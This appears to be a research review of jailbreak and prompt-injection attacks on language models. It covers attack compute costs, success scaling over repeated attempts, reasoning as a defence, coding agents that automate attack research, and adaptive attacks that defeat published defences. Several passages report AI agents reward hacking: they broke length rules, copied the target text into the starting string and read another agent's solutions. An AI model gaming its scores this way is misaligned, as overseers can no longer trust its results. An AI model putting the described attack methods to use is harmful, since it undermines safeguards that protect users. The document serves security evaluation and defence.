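The safety training helped against PAIR, which also writes ordinary language, and barely changed the templates' success rate. But the gradient search, which produces strings unlike normal prose, succeeded almost twice as often after the training. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the training prompts and the attack. The comparison covers only one pair of models, but it shows that a defence can make a model more resistant to one kind of attack and less resistant to another.

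GPT-5.6 Sol is more encouraging, because it also resisted most attempts by Yin and colleagues' attacker, which was not used in its training. But that attacker writes prompt injections, as OpenAI's own attacker does, so resisting it is an easier test of generalisation than moving from ordinary-language attacks to gradient-based strings.

A joint training loop therefore needs several kinds of attackers, and testers need at least one that the developer has kept out of training. OpenAI's plan to train stronger successors to its attacker would help against new strategies of the same kind, but not necessarily against attacks that place their text somewhere else or don't use ordinary language.

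### What different attacks cost

In Ehghaghi and colleagues' version of the gradient search, each step computes a gradient and tests 128 candidate strings on the target, while each step of PAIR uses an attacker model to write one new prompt. A comparison that gives both attacks ten steps therefore leaves out most of the difference in computing effort.

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, put four attacks on a common scale of FLOPs. Besides PAIR and the gradient search, they tested AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and best-of-N, which makes many random changes to capitalisation and spelling. They used 200 harmful goals and fitted each attack's results with

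score(*B*) = *a* + *b*(1 − e^(−*cB*)),

where *B* is the computing spent. The score starts at *a*, rises quickly at first, and levels off at *a* + *b*. The table shows the fitted values against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-5 gave each response a score from 1 to 10 for how seriously it broke the safety rules, and a separate score from 0 to 10 for how closely its content matched the attacker's goal.

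| Attack | Starting safety-violation score | Highest safety-violation score | Highest relevance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 3.2 | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| Best-of-N | 3.8 | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| AutoDAN | 7.2 | 8.9 | 3.0 |
| PAIR | 9.1 | 9.8 | 3.9 |

PAIR's violation score started above the level the other attacks eventually reached, so PAIR clearly needed the least compute to get a high score. But many of the responses it obtained had little to do with the original goal. The responses to best-of-N were more relevant, probably because changing capital letters leaves the request intact. The paper calls its average violation score an attack success rate, but a score of 9.8 doesn't mean 98% of attacks succeeded.

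Wang and colleagues also tested whether an easier objective explains why PAIR needs less computing than the gradient search. PAIR's attacker model is used to elicit any harmful answer, while the gradient search is used to elicit a particular opening. When they instructed PAIR to elicit that exact opening too, its ceiling fell only to 8.6.

Both methods then started from the same seven prompts. PAIR's next rewrite made the desired text more likely for six of them, but a step of the gradient search did so for only two. This suggests that a language model proposes better changes than the gradient. But the prompts came from a run of PAIR, which may have favoured that method.

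Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how the computing effort of an attack changes with the size of the target model. The table gives the average computing, in TFLOPs per request, that each attack needed to succeed on half of the requests to Qwen2.5 chat models.

| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 |
| PAIR | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
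| Known templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the compute required rose 20-fold for the gradient search but only about 2.5-fold for PAIR and 2.8-fold for the templates. Much of the 20-fold rise comes from running a larger target. Each of the 128 candidate tests takes 14 times as much compute on a model with 14 times as many parameters. PAIR queries the target only once per step, and its attacker model and judge use about the same amount of compute whatever the target.

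Larger target models therefore give less protection against model-driven attacks than against gradient searches. An attacker using a commercial model pays per token rather than per FLOP, but the number of queries still matters. The tests also ran the gradient search for ten steps instead of the usual 500, so it was far from full strength.

Ehghaghi and colleagues also attacked Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. On the copy trained only on example answers, the templates took 52.4 TFLOPs to break half of the requests. The compute needed fell to 40.9 TFLOPs after training on comparisons between better and worse answers, and to 25.7 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, although both stages are meant to improve the model.

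Both papers varied the targets and the types of attack but not the attacker model, so they don't test Sultana and colleagues' prediction that a more capable attacker will need fewer rounds. Even if a more capable attacker does need fewer rounds, the attack takes less compute only if that saving outweighs the extra compute used per round. For example, an attacker that uses four times as much compute per round has to finish in less than a quarter of the rounds to use less overall.

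### Success over many attempts

An attacker can also use more compute by sending the same prompt repeatedly. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) explain how the benefit of repetition depends on the requests that the target refuses most reliably. If the target answers a request safely with probability *P* and its responses are independent, it answers safely *k* times in a row with probability *P*^*k*. The share of requests that have not drawn an unsafe answer after *k* attempts is the average of *P*^*k* over all requests.

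Halder and colleagues assume that *P* has a highest value e^(−μ), and that the share of requests within a small relative distance ε of it is proportional to ε^ν. For large *k*, the unbroken share is then approximately

*C* × *k*^(−ν) × e^(−μ*k*).

If the target's chance of giving an unsafe answer gets arbitrarily close to zero on some requests, μ is zero and the unbroken share falls as a power of *k*. With ν = 0.5 and *C* = 1, it falls to 1% after 10,000 attempts. If the target gives an unsafe answer at least 10% of the time even on its safest request, the share falls exponentially, and 44 attempts are enough to bring it to 1%. Halder and colleagues call these polynomial and exponential growth in attack success, although the success rate can't exceed 100%.

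In experiments by Halder and colleagues, attaching a jailbreak string could move a model from slow improvement to fast. For Llama-3.2-3B, the highest probability of a safe answer fell from nearly 1 to about 0.9 when they added a string from a gradient search. A stronger OpenAI model, whose name varies within the paper, stayed close to the slower power law. They conclude that the outcome depends on how strong the attack is relative to the target's safety training. But they could not run a gradient search on a closed model, so the string they used may have transferred poorly.

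To explain how the two patterns could arise, the paper compares a language model to a spin glass, a magnetic material with many different stable arrangements. In this theory, each response is a long string of +1s and −1s, and similar responses form clusters, some of which count as unsafe. A jailbreak acts like a magnetic field that pushes responses towards the unsafe clusters. A weak field produces the power law and a strong one the exponential. The theory assumes very long responses and a particular kind of randomness, and it matches only the general shape of the experimental results. It shows one mechanism that could produce both patterns but doesn't establish that language models work this way.

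*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both patterns for best-of-N attacks. In Biroli's model, the difficulty of requests follows a bell curve, so the exponent of the apparent power law slowly rises as the attacker makes more attempts. Biroli fitted the model to at most 100 attempts on open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and it correctly predicted the results at 10,000 attempts. If the model is right, a power law fitted to a short test would underestimate what a persistent attacker can do.

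Biroli suggests that the exponential pattern may come from small test sets. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once the attacker has broken nearly all the others, the remaining failures come from that one and shrink exponentially with further attempts. A larger set would probably include harder requests and delay the exponential pattern. Testers who want to estimate success at thousands of attempts therefore need many requests as well as many attempts.

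Neither theory covers attacks that adapt after failed attempts. PAIR and Dynamic Deceptor revise their text after each response, so their attempts aren't independent. A better attacker model could make each attempt more useful than the last, and the formulas have no term for that.

### Reasoning time as a defence

A defender can also use more computing on each answer by letting the model reason for longer before it responds. Zaremba and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, without adversarially training the models on the tasks or telling them what kind of attack to expect.

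In one group of tests, the model had to solve a maths problem while ignoring a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. Other tests put malicious instructions on a web page. In many of these tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, even against attackers with more attempts or longer prompts. In a few, the rate rose at first because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions.

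Longer reasoning was a less reliable defence against requests for harmful information. The attacker could often word a request so that answering it did not clearly break the rules. For example, people may disagree about whether general information on plagiarism is detailed enough to help someone cheat. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more carefully with more time but can't repair a vague one. The model also has to know the rules and distinguish its instructions from other text, and their experiments don't show that reasoning helps with either.

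They also describe attacks on the reasoning itself, including one that tries to make the model think less. Attackers have a reason to do this when a defence depends on long reasoning.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning can also make smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 more robust, but only when the attacker can't see the reasoning. When the attacker could read it, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. One likely reason is that the model has more chances to write something harmful in a longer text, even if its final answer is a refusal.

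A developer can hide a model's reasoning, but Wu and colleagues warn that this may not be enough. Attackers may be able to extract hidden reasoning, and a model that uses tools while it reasons may act before it reaches a final answer. Anyone who runs an open model can read everything it writes.

The benefit of extra reasoning also depends on how robust the model already is. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data, because the model can recognise them and apply its rules. Adversarial training makes more kinds of attack familiar, so adversarially trained models should gain most from extra reasoning. Less robust models also benefited when the researchers weakened the attack, which fits this explanation.

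The gain from longer reasoning can be small even in a recent and fairly robust model, as Yin and colleagues found when they raised GPT-5.6-Terra's reasoning effort. Their attacker's injections seemed compatible with the user's request, so they resembled Zaremba and colleagues' ambiguous requests more than an instruction to answer 42. Longer reasoning probably helps most against attacks that are obvious once the model examines them, and a more capable attacker model can learn to avoid such attacks.

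## Experiments in which AI agents write the attack algorithms

Using a newer attacker model does not change the parts of an attack that people designed, such as PAIR's instructions. If target models become resistant to everything a design can produce, someone has to change the design. In 2026, several research groups used coding agents to do this. Coding agents are language models that write programs, run them and use the results to decide what to try next.

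An agent that writes an attack algorithm produces a program that searches for attack texts, whereas a model that writes attacks directly produces a text for a particular request. Anyone can run the program on new requests and targets without the agent, so an attacker would need a capable agent only to develop it.

### How the *Claudini* agents search

Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026), in *Claudini*, had agents improve gradient-based attacks, which use the target's weights to find an effective string of tokens. (Panfilov also led the capability-gap study.) The agents started with the code and results of 33 earlier methods. Every method had the same computing budget, so none could win just by running longer. The agents then repeated four steps:

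1. Read the existing methods and their scores.
2. Propose a new method and write the code for it.
3. Run the code within the computing budget.
4. Study the result and start again, with the new method added to the library.

The score is essentially the loss that Zou and colleagues' search minimised, added up over the tokens of the text the attacker wants the model to write. If that text consists of tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ and the attack string is *x*, then

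loss(*x*) = −Σ log *p*(*t*ᵢ | input, *x*, *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ₋₁).

A lower loss means the model is more likely to write the target text. The agents saw only the loss on a few training cases. The researchers then tested the finished methods on cases the agents hadn't seen.

### Results on unseen requests and models

The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that checks whether messages break a safety policy. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, developed its methods on a single harmful request. On 40 other requests, about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, its best method got 80% past the model, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. A second, independent run reached 75% with a very different algorithm, so the result doesn't depend on finding one particular algorithm.

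These figures are probably a little high, because the researchers reported the version from each run that did best on those same 40 requests. But selection probably doesn't explain all of the agent's 13-request lead over the earlier methods. In their original abstract, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues reported success rates of up to 40% for the agent and at most 10% for earlier methods. The success rates therefore seem to depend heavily on the test conditions, though the agent led by at least 30 percentage points both times.

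The second target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers trained to ignore instructions hidden in documents. The agent had developed its methods on three small models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, by trying to make them write random tokens. Its best method succeeded on all 50 test documents, compared with 82% for the best earlier method. The paper calls the small models unrelated to the target, although Meta-SecAlign is built on a newer Llama model.

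Only the algorithm carried over to Meta-SecAlign, so the program still had to use the target's weights to search for a new string for each document. The attack also just had to make the model answer with one fixed word, which may be easier than making an agent carry out a harmful action.

The researchers also compared the agent with Optuna, a program that automatically tunes a method's settings. Optuna ran 2,500 trials, 100 on each of 25 earlier methods, while the agent ran about 100 experiments. On the training cases for Qwen-2.5-7B, the agent reached a loss of 0.12, about a tenth of Optuna's lowest. The agent's advantage was much smaller on unseen cases across five models. The table compares the agent's method with the Optuna-tuned method with the lowest average loss.

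| Target model | Best tuned earlier method | Agent's method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.16 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.27 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.86 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.01 | 0.77 |
| Average | 2.51 | 1.85 |

The published losses appear to be averages per token. If so, a loss of 0.27 means the model gives each wanted token a probability of about 76%, while 2.24 means about 11%. The agent's method did worse than the tuned one on Llama-2-7B, even though the agent had used that model during development, but much better on Llama-3-8B, which the agent had never used. The tenfold figure therefore overstates the general improvement, which is about a quarter.

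### What the library contributes

The researchers tested how much the agents relied on earlier human work by removing the library and leaving only Zou and colleagues' original search. The agents could still use the internet. The table shows the best training loss on Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Agent | With the full library | With one method |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 6.03 |

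Without the library, even Opus did worse than Optuna, whose best training loss was 1.41, and worse than GPT-5.5 with the library. Having the library therefore mattered more than which of the two agents was used. Opus found a relevant method online and downloaded a small model to help run it, while GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted the settings of the search it already had.

Even with the library, most progress came from combining earlier methods and tuning the result. The method that succeeded on every Meta-SecAlign document combines two published ideas. One lets each position in the string hold a mixture of tokens and gradually narrows that mixture to a single token, and the other rescales the gradient as it passes back through the network. The few new ideas were mostly ways to restart a search that had stopped improving.

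Panfilov, Romov and colleagues suspect that their set-up limited the agents, because agents had to run a complete attack to test any idea, while a human researcher can check a hunch halfway through. They may be right, but for now the agents' success depends on a supply of published attacks, most of which people wrote.

### Whether newer agents do better

*Claudini* also compares four agents, each with the full library:

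| Agent | Training loss | Loss on unseen cases |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and independently combined the same two methods. GPT-5.5 is newer than Opus but did much worse. GLM-5.1 did worse than the best tuned earlier method.

This comparison doesn't show whether newer models are better at attack research, because the agents came from four developers, worked in different software and apparently had one main run each. GPT-5.5 also found a shortcut within eight attempts. It copied the wanted text into the starting string, which gave it the lowest loss of any agent even though its search method was no better. The researchers told it to stop and left that version out of the comparison. A fairer test would run successive models from one developer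 in the same software, several times each.

GPT-5.5 wrote dozens of attack programs in this experiment, although it had refused or sidestepped most requests to rewrite harmful posts in *EvoHarmBench*. One likely reason is that the task looks like ordinary optimisation research, since random tokens contain nothing harmful. Training models to refuse to write attacks may therefore do little to stop them from writing attack algorithms.

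### Reward hacking and access to weights

An agent that sees only a score may raise it without improving the attack. In the first run against GPT-OSS-Safeguard, Opus stopped finding real improvements after about 95 versions and began to exploit the scoring. It made the string longer than the rules allowed, tried many random starting points and reused the best string from earlier runs. These versions, about half of the run's 189, brought the training loss down to 0.028 but did not help on unseen requests.

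In another run, GPT-5.5 detected that a Claude agent was using the same processors, looked at that agent's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point. If nobody tests the program on unseen cases and watches for such behaviour, an attacker could easily end up with a program that works only on its training cases.

The finished methods need the target's weights, so outsiders can use them only on open models, though developers can also test their own closed ones. Panfilov, Romov and colleagues argue that every new defence should at least have to survive this kind of automated attack. Each run used five data-centre graphics processors and an ordinary agent subscription costing $20 to $200, which is a modest expense for a research group.

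### Breaking published defences

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) had earlier tested whether agents can break defences for image classifiers. The agent receives a defence's code and must write a program that changes images slightly so that the classifier mislabels them. The agent succeeds if the classifier's accuracy falls below half its original level. The benchmark contains 51 real implementations of defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. A successful agent has to tailor its attack to one defence, while the *Claudini* agents looked for algorithms that work on many models.

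*Claudini* cites success rates of 21% on the real defences and 75% on the exercises, but no single model achieved both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the second. In the version published later in 2025, Carlini and colleagues report higher rates:

| Agent | Exercises | Real defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
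| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

On the real defences, each newer Claude model did better than the last. This is more direct evidence than *Claudini* offers that better agents do better attack research, though Opus 4 is also in a larger class of model than the two Sonnets. The exercises alone would have hidden this improvement, since Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4 look almost equal on them.

The improvement may have little to do with new ideas about attacks. In the first version, Carlini and colleagues recorded where Sonnet 3.7 got stuck. The model got 31 of the 51 defences running in the required form and made 22 of them suitable for computing gradients. A simple one-step attack then worked on 13 and the full attack on 11. Most failures therefore came before the attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the library TensorFlow, because the models kept calling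 functions that version didn't have.

Better general programming skill should therefore raise these success rates even if nobody teaches the models anything about attacks. The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and agents have since become far better at long programming tasks, so 37% is probably well below what current agents could achieve.

### Attack research without the target's weights

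Agents can also write programs that attack closed models, since a program can send queries and read the replies. In *AutoRISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) gave Opus 4.6 a program that generates jailbreaks with nine known techniques. They ran the experiment three times against GPT-4.1, each time allowing Opus to make different changes to the program, and measured the attack success rate in the last 13 of 30 rounds.

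| What the agent could change | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Numerical settings only | 46% |
| Settings and new prompt templates | 64% |
| Any part of the program | 79% |

The agent was the same each time, so this experiment isolates the effect of the fixed design. It suggests that human-written instructions can limit a capable attacker, which we could not learn from PAIR's design alone. However, the experiment included only one run of each kind, against one fairly old target.

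Newer targets were much harder to attack, with the original techniques succeeding only 1% to 2% of the time against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. The agent then switched to a made-up code against GPT-5.4 and long prompts full of examples against o4-mini. Both resemble attacks that other researchers published in 2024, although Gautam and colleagues call them inventions. The agent's instructions also included a list of techniques and hints about frontier models.

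The researchers sent 200 of the successful prompts from this run to the models again. The prompts succeeded 12.2% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 8.5% on GPT-5.2, which the agent had not attacked during the search. Stored prompts remained a weak attack on these models even when an agent had just written them.

In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) had their agents store explanations as well as attacks. An agent must first state why an attack should work, what condition the attack needs and what result would prove the explanation wrong. It keeps the explanation only after at least three tests have confirmed it. If the attack later fails on a new model, the tester can check whether the condition no longer holds or the attack only needs rewriting.

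The agents ran on Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and studied the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, which were running three other models. On unseen cases, with one attempt each, attacks based on the stored explanations succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the best competing method, from *AutoRISE*. But the competing methods used Qwen-3.7-Max to develop their attacks, so part of the lead may come from the stronger agents.

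The test also included the benchmarks' own published attacks, unchanged. These averaged about 37%, more than any of the competing automated methods. Reusable explanations are promising, but on these tasks the agents' lead over the published attacks was about 10 points.

Mao and colleagues also removed a reviewing agent that looked for gaps and reward hacking. Success during development fell only slightly, from 74.0% to 72.5%, but success on unseen cases fell by 17.8 points. As in *Claudini*, the development score poorly predicted whether an attack would work elsewhere.

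In *RedDarwin*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to update old attacks. They turned 47 published jailbreak methods into programs and had an agent, Kimi K3, revise them against four recent models. The average success rate rose from 18.8% to 47.3%, and 44 of the 47 methods improved. The success rate of one method, which replaces words with emoji, rose from 0.5% to 60.5% while the method kept its basic idea. The idea behind a stored attack may therefore still be effective even if the stored version no longer works.

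Those averages come from the requests and models used for the revisions, which favours the new versions. On new requests and three models that the agent hadn't used, a selection of the best new methods averaged 64.6%, compared with 37.5% for the best original ones. But revised programs, like trained attackers, can overfit to the models they were developed against. One new method fell from 96.5% during development to 12% on Gemini 3.8 Flash, where the best original method reached 80%.

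An agent can make up for this by choosing among the methods and adapting them to the target. With ten queries per request, the agent succeeded on all 50 test requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, 92% of those to Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% of those to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Sol had resisted most of Yin and colleagues' prompt injections, but its robustness to those evidently doesn't extend to jailbreaks. The agent had practised on the related model GPT-5.6 Luna, and Ma and colleagues suggest this may partly explain its perfect score on Sol.

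They also tested two agents on Gemini 3.8 Flash with and without the library:

| Agent | No library | Original methods | Original and revised methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 30% | – | 50% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 50% | 75% |

The agents did about equally well without help, and both improved with the full library, Kimi much more than Grok. With only 20 requests, each one changes a rate by five percentage points. Still, the results are consistent with *Claudini*'s conclusion that an agent's attacks depend heavily on the earlier methods available to it.

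## Robustness benchmarks re-tested with adaptive attacks

Developers often test a new defence on a set of published attacks and report that few succeed. A real attacker can study the defence and tailor the attack to it, which security researchers call an adaptive attack. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had reported success rates near zero.

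### One loop, four kinds of attack

The team used existing kinds of attack, which they describe as versions of a single loop:

1. Propose some attack texts.
2. Score them by sending them to the defended system and checking what it does.
3. Select the most promising ones.
4. Use the results to update how the next texts are proposed, and repeat.

| Version | What proposes the texts | How the proposals improve |
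|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | The target model's gradients | The program keeps the token changes that score best |
| Reinforcement learning | An attacker model | Training changes its weights |
| Search | An untuned language model | It sees earlier attempts and their scores |
| Human | Competition participants | They watch what the system does and try again |

In the search version, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes new attack texts after seeing a sample of earlier ones, along with the defended system's responses and a second model's ratings from 1 to 10. Like PAIR, this attack is model-driven, but it has a larger memory and can make up to 800 queries per scenario. The reinforcement-learning version uses a trained attacker that also receives the part of the defence's paper explaining how the defence works. Nasr and colleagues ran the gradient version against only one defence because they find such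 attacks unreliable on language models. For the human version, they held an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

They tried only the versions they thought most likely to work on each defence. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because automated attackers can exploit the scoring, as in *Claudini*. One attacker had to make a model print a certain phrase, and learned to repeat the phrase many times until the model echoed it.

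### Static and adaptive results

Some of the 12 defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting, for example, marks off the text that the model should trust. Nasr and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools such as email. Their search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time, compared with as little as 1% for the stored attack.

Other defences train the model to resist attacks. Meta-SecAlign's developers reported that AgentDojo's stored attack succeeded 2% of the time, while the search attack reached 96%. Circuit breakers had stopped the older attacker on all 100 requests that Kumar and colleagues tried, but the reinforcement-learning attacker, which could adapt to them, succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests.

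A third group of defences puts a separate detector in front of the model. PIGuard was the most effective of the four detectors, but attacks still succeeded 71% of the time when it protected Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with at least 90% for the other three. PIGuard also blocked legitimate work, reducing the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

The remaining defences depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. MELON runs the agent a second time with a dummy task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions again. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time, sometimes by luck, when the attacker model had no description of MELON. With a description, the attacker model wrote injections that took effect only during the real task, and the success rate rose to 95%.

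The table shows some of the AgentDojo results in more detail. The last column gives the median number of queries before the first success, leaving out scenarios where the search never succeeded.

| Model and defence | Stored attack | Search attack | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B, no added defence | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 30% | 100% | 13 |
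| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no defence | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |

The 1% in the headline contrast for Spotlighting came from adding it to Meta-SecAlign, which already resisted the stored attack. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, Spotlighting made almost no difference to either attack.

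On GPT-5 Mini, however, Spotlighting cut the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47% without making the agent less useful. This doesn't fit Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that prompt defences add no robustness. With 80 scenarios, a 28-point drop is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of scenarios, though the search's results also vary a good deal from run to run. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would defeat GPT-5 Mini too, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

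The stored attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so using it to compare defences for this model would have given all of them a perfect score.

### People against the search program

The human competition and the search attack overlapped on 29 scenarios. In each scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But hundreds of people took part and the search ran only once, and several independent runs would probably have done better. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

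So a strong individual and the program were about equally good, and the perfect score came from having many people try. That is still a good reason to include people in a test, because a released model also faces many attackers with different ideas, and only one of them has to succeed.

### Defences that the results don't cover

Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which an agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text. An injection can't change that plan, so the attack would have failed in most of their scenarios. Adaptive attacks therefore don't defeat every design, but these defences suit only tasks whose steps the agent can work out in advance, which makes the agent less useful.

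A more recent detector has also survived an adaptive test by its own developers. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first attacked earlier detectors that monitor a model's internal activity. One of these, HiddenDetect, checks certain layers for activity that normally precedes a refusal. The researchers added a penalty for this activity to the gradient search. On the small open model Vicuna, 90% of the resulting prompts both drew a harmful answer and escaped detection.

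Their own detector follows a prompt through successive layers and records how close it stays to ordinary prompts. It still caught 85% of jailbreaks on Vicuna when the attacker knew how it worked. This is far better than the earlier detectors, but a test by outsiders would be stronger evidence. The paper's adaptive attacks build on the gradient search, which Nasr's team found to be the least reliable version, and Vicuna dates from 2023. Attacks that use reinforcement learning or a model-driven search might evade the detector more often.

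### Why testers assume unlimited effort

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the defence and has a large amount of computing power, because a failed attack is little evidence that a defence works if the tester stopped too early. Cryptographers make a similar assumption. A good cipher also depends on the attacker's limited computing power, but breaking it would take more than any existing technology can provide, so it is far more secure than a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day.

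Real attackers, however, have budgets. Suppose a successful injection is worth $5 to a fraudster and each query costs 10 cents. If finding one takes 14 queries, the attack costs $1.40 and is profitable. If a defence raises the number to 74, the attack costs $7.40 and no longer pays, even though it would eventually succeed. A defence can therefore be worth having even if it can be broken. Nasr's team take a similar view of detectors, which they consider useful against unsophisticated attackers.

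As with the spammer's strings, the extra effort matters less if the attacker can reuse the result. The fraudster could find one injection that works on their own account, then put it on a web page that thousands of other people's agents will read.

Most of these defences fail against attackers with a modest budget as well as those with an unlimited one. The team tested 32 combinations of model and defence on AgentDojo, and in all but one the median successful search took fewer than 100 queries. When the outcome depends on effort, as with GPT-5 Mini, the success rate is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the budget, as the studies of computing effort did.

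### What goes out of date in a benchmark

Besides attacks, a jailbreak benchmark needs harmful requests, a judge and often an attacker model, and each of these can become outdated.

| Part of the benchmark | What changes over time | Effect on the measured attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Models learn to refuse their wording | Falls |
| Stored attacks | Developers train models to resist them | Falls |
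| Attacker model | Targets improve while it stays the same | Falls |
| Judge | The benchmark's maintainers update it | Rises or falls |
| Any part that is public | Developers train on it, on purpose or by accident | Falls on this benchmark only |

Most of these changes lower the score, so a benchmark that nobody maintains will tend to show models becoming safer even if they aren't.

*Intent Laundering* (2026) tested ten models on requests from two widely used benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, after removing the wording that openly signals harm while trying to keep each request's purpose. The average attack success rate rose from 3.86% to 87.54% on AdvBench, and from 10.55% to 79.10% on HarmBench. If the reworded requests still ask for the same thing, the models had mostly been refusing because of the wording. But removing harmful language can also make a request less harmful.

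Outdated requests can also distort a benchmark that compares attacked requests with plain ones. Maple and colleagues define a model's Resilience Gap as the rise in unsafe responses when a jailbreak disguises the request. In the MLCommons results, the average rate of unsafe responses was 11.08% for plain requests and 18.65% for disguised ones, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. If later models learned to refuse the plain wording, so that the plain rate fell to 3%, while the disguised requests worked as well as before, the gap would grow to about 16 points. The models would then look less resilient although they had become no easier to attack.

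An outdated attacker model may also explain some low scores. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran TAP, a relative of PAIR, against GPT-5.1, and it never succeeded. TAP writes new prompts for every target, but the researchers ran each attack with the default settings from its original paper, and TAP dates from 2023. A newer attacker model might have done better, but the experiment didn't test this.

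Judges can distort benchmark results even before they become outdated. *JailMeter* found that a judge can miss every successful attack when its underlying model is replaced with a newer one, and the MLCommons judges tended to label safe responses unsafe. If a benchmark's maintainers publish the judge, a developer can build it into the product and block every response it would mark as harmful. The product would then get a perfect score, even where the judge is wrong.

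McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, looked for weaknesses of this kind in 26 popular benchmarks. They listed ways a benchmark can mislead its users, estimated how serious each is, and gave credit for precautions. For example, they rated the risk that developers can run a test as often as they like at 0.8 out of 1. Restricting access lowers the likelihood by 70%, which leaves a risk of 0.24.

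Half of the 26 benchmarks scored 5 or less out of 100 on longevity, which covers how well a benchmark keeps its value over time. The two highest scorers were AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark (75), and the private version of the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles (52). Both have secret official test items. The scores reflect expert judgement, and some of the experts had helped build AILuminate. The experts also found too few long-lived benchmarks to check whether those with high scores last longer.

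Secrecy hurts science because outsiders can't repeat the test. Maple and colleagues try to limit this harm by keeping full records of prompts, responses and scores, which approved auditors can inspect.

### Safer model or outdated test

Suppose a benchmark's stored attacks succeed 40% of the time against a developer's 2025 model and 10% against its 2026 model. As with jailbreaks replayed on successive releases, the drop alone doesn't show whether the new model is safer or has only learned to recognise these particular attacks.

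To find out, the tester can run a freshly adapted attack on both models, with the same attacker model, budget, requests and judge. These are invented results:

| | 2025 model | 2026 model |
|---|---|---|
| Stored attacks | 40% | 10% |
| Fresh attack, if the stored attacks are outdated | 70% | 68% |
| Fresh attack, if the new model is safer | 70% | 20% |

The tester needs to run the fresh attack on both the old model and the new one. If it succeeded 30% of the time on the new model, that would be three times the stored attacks' rate, but the fresh attack may just be stronger. Without a result for the old model, the tester can't tell whether the new model is more robust.

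Another control can detect training on the test itself. The tester writes new examples of the same kinds of attack, checks on the old model that they are about as effective as the originals, and runs them on the new model. If the new examples succeed 35% of the time and the originals only 10%, the model has probably learned to resist the original examples rather than the technique.

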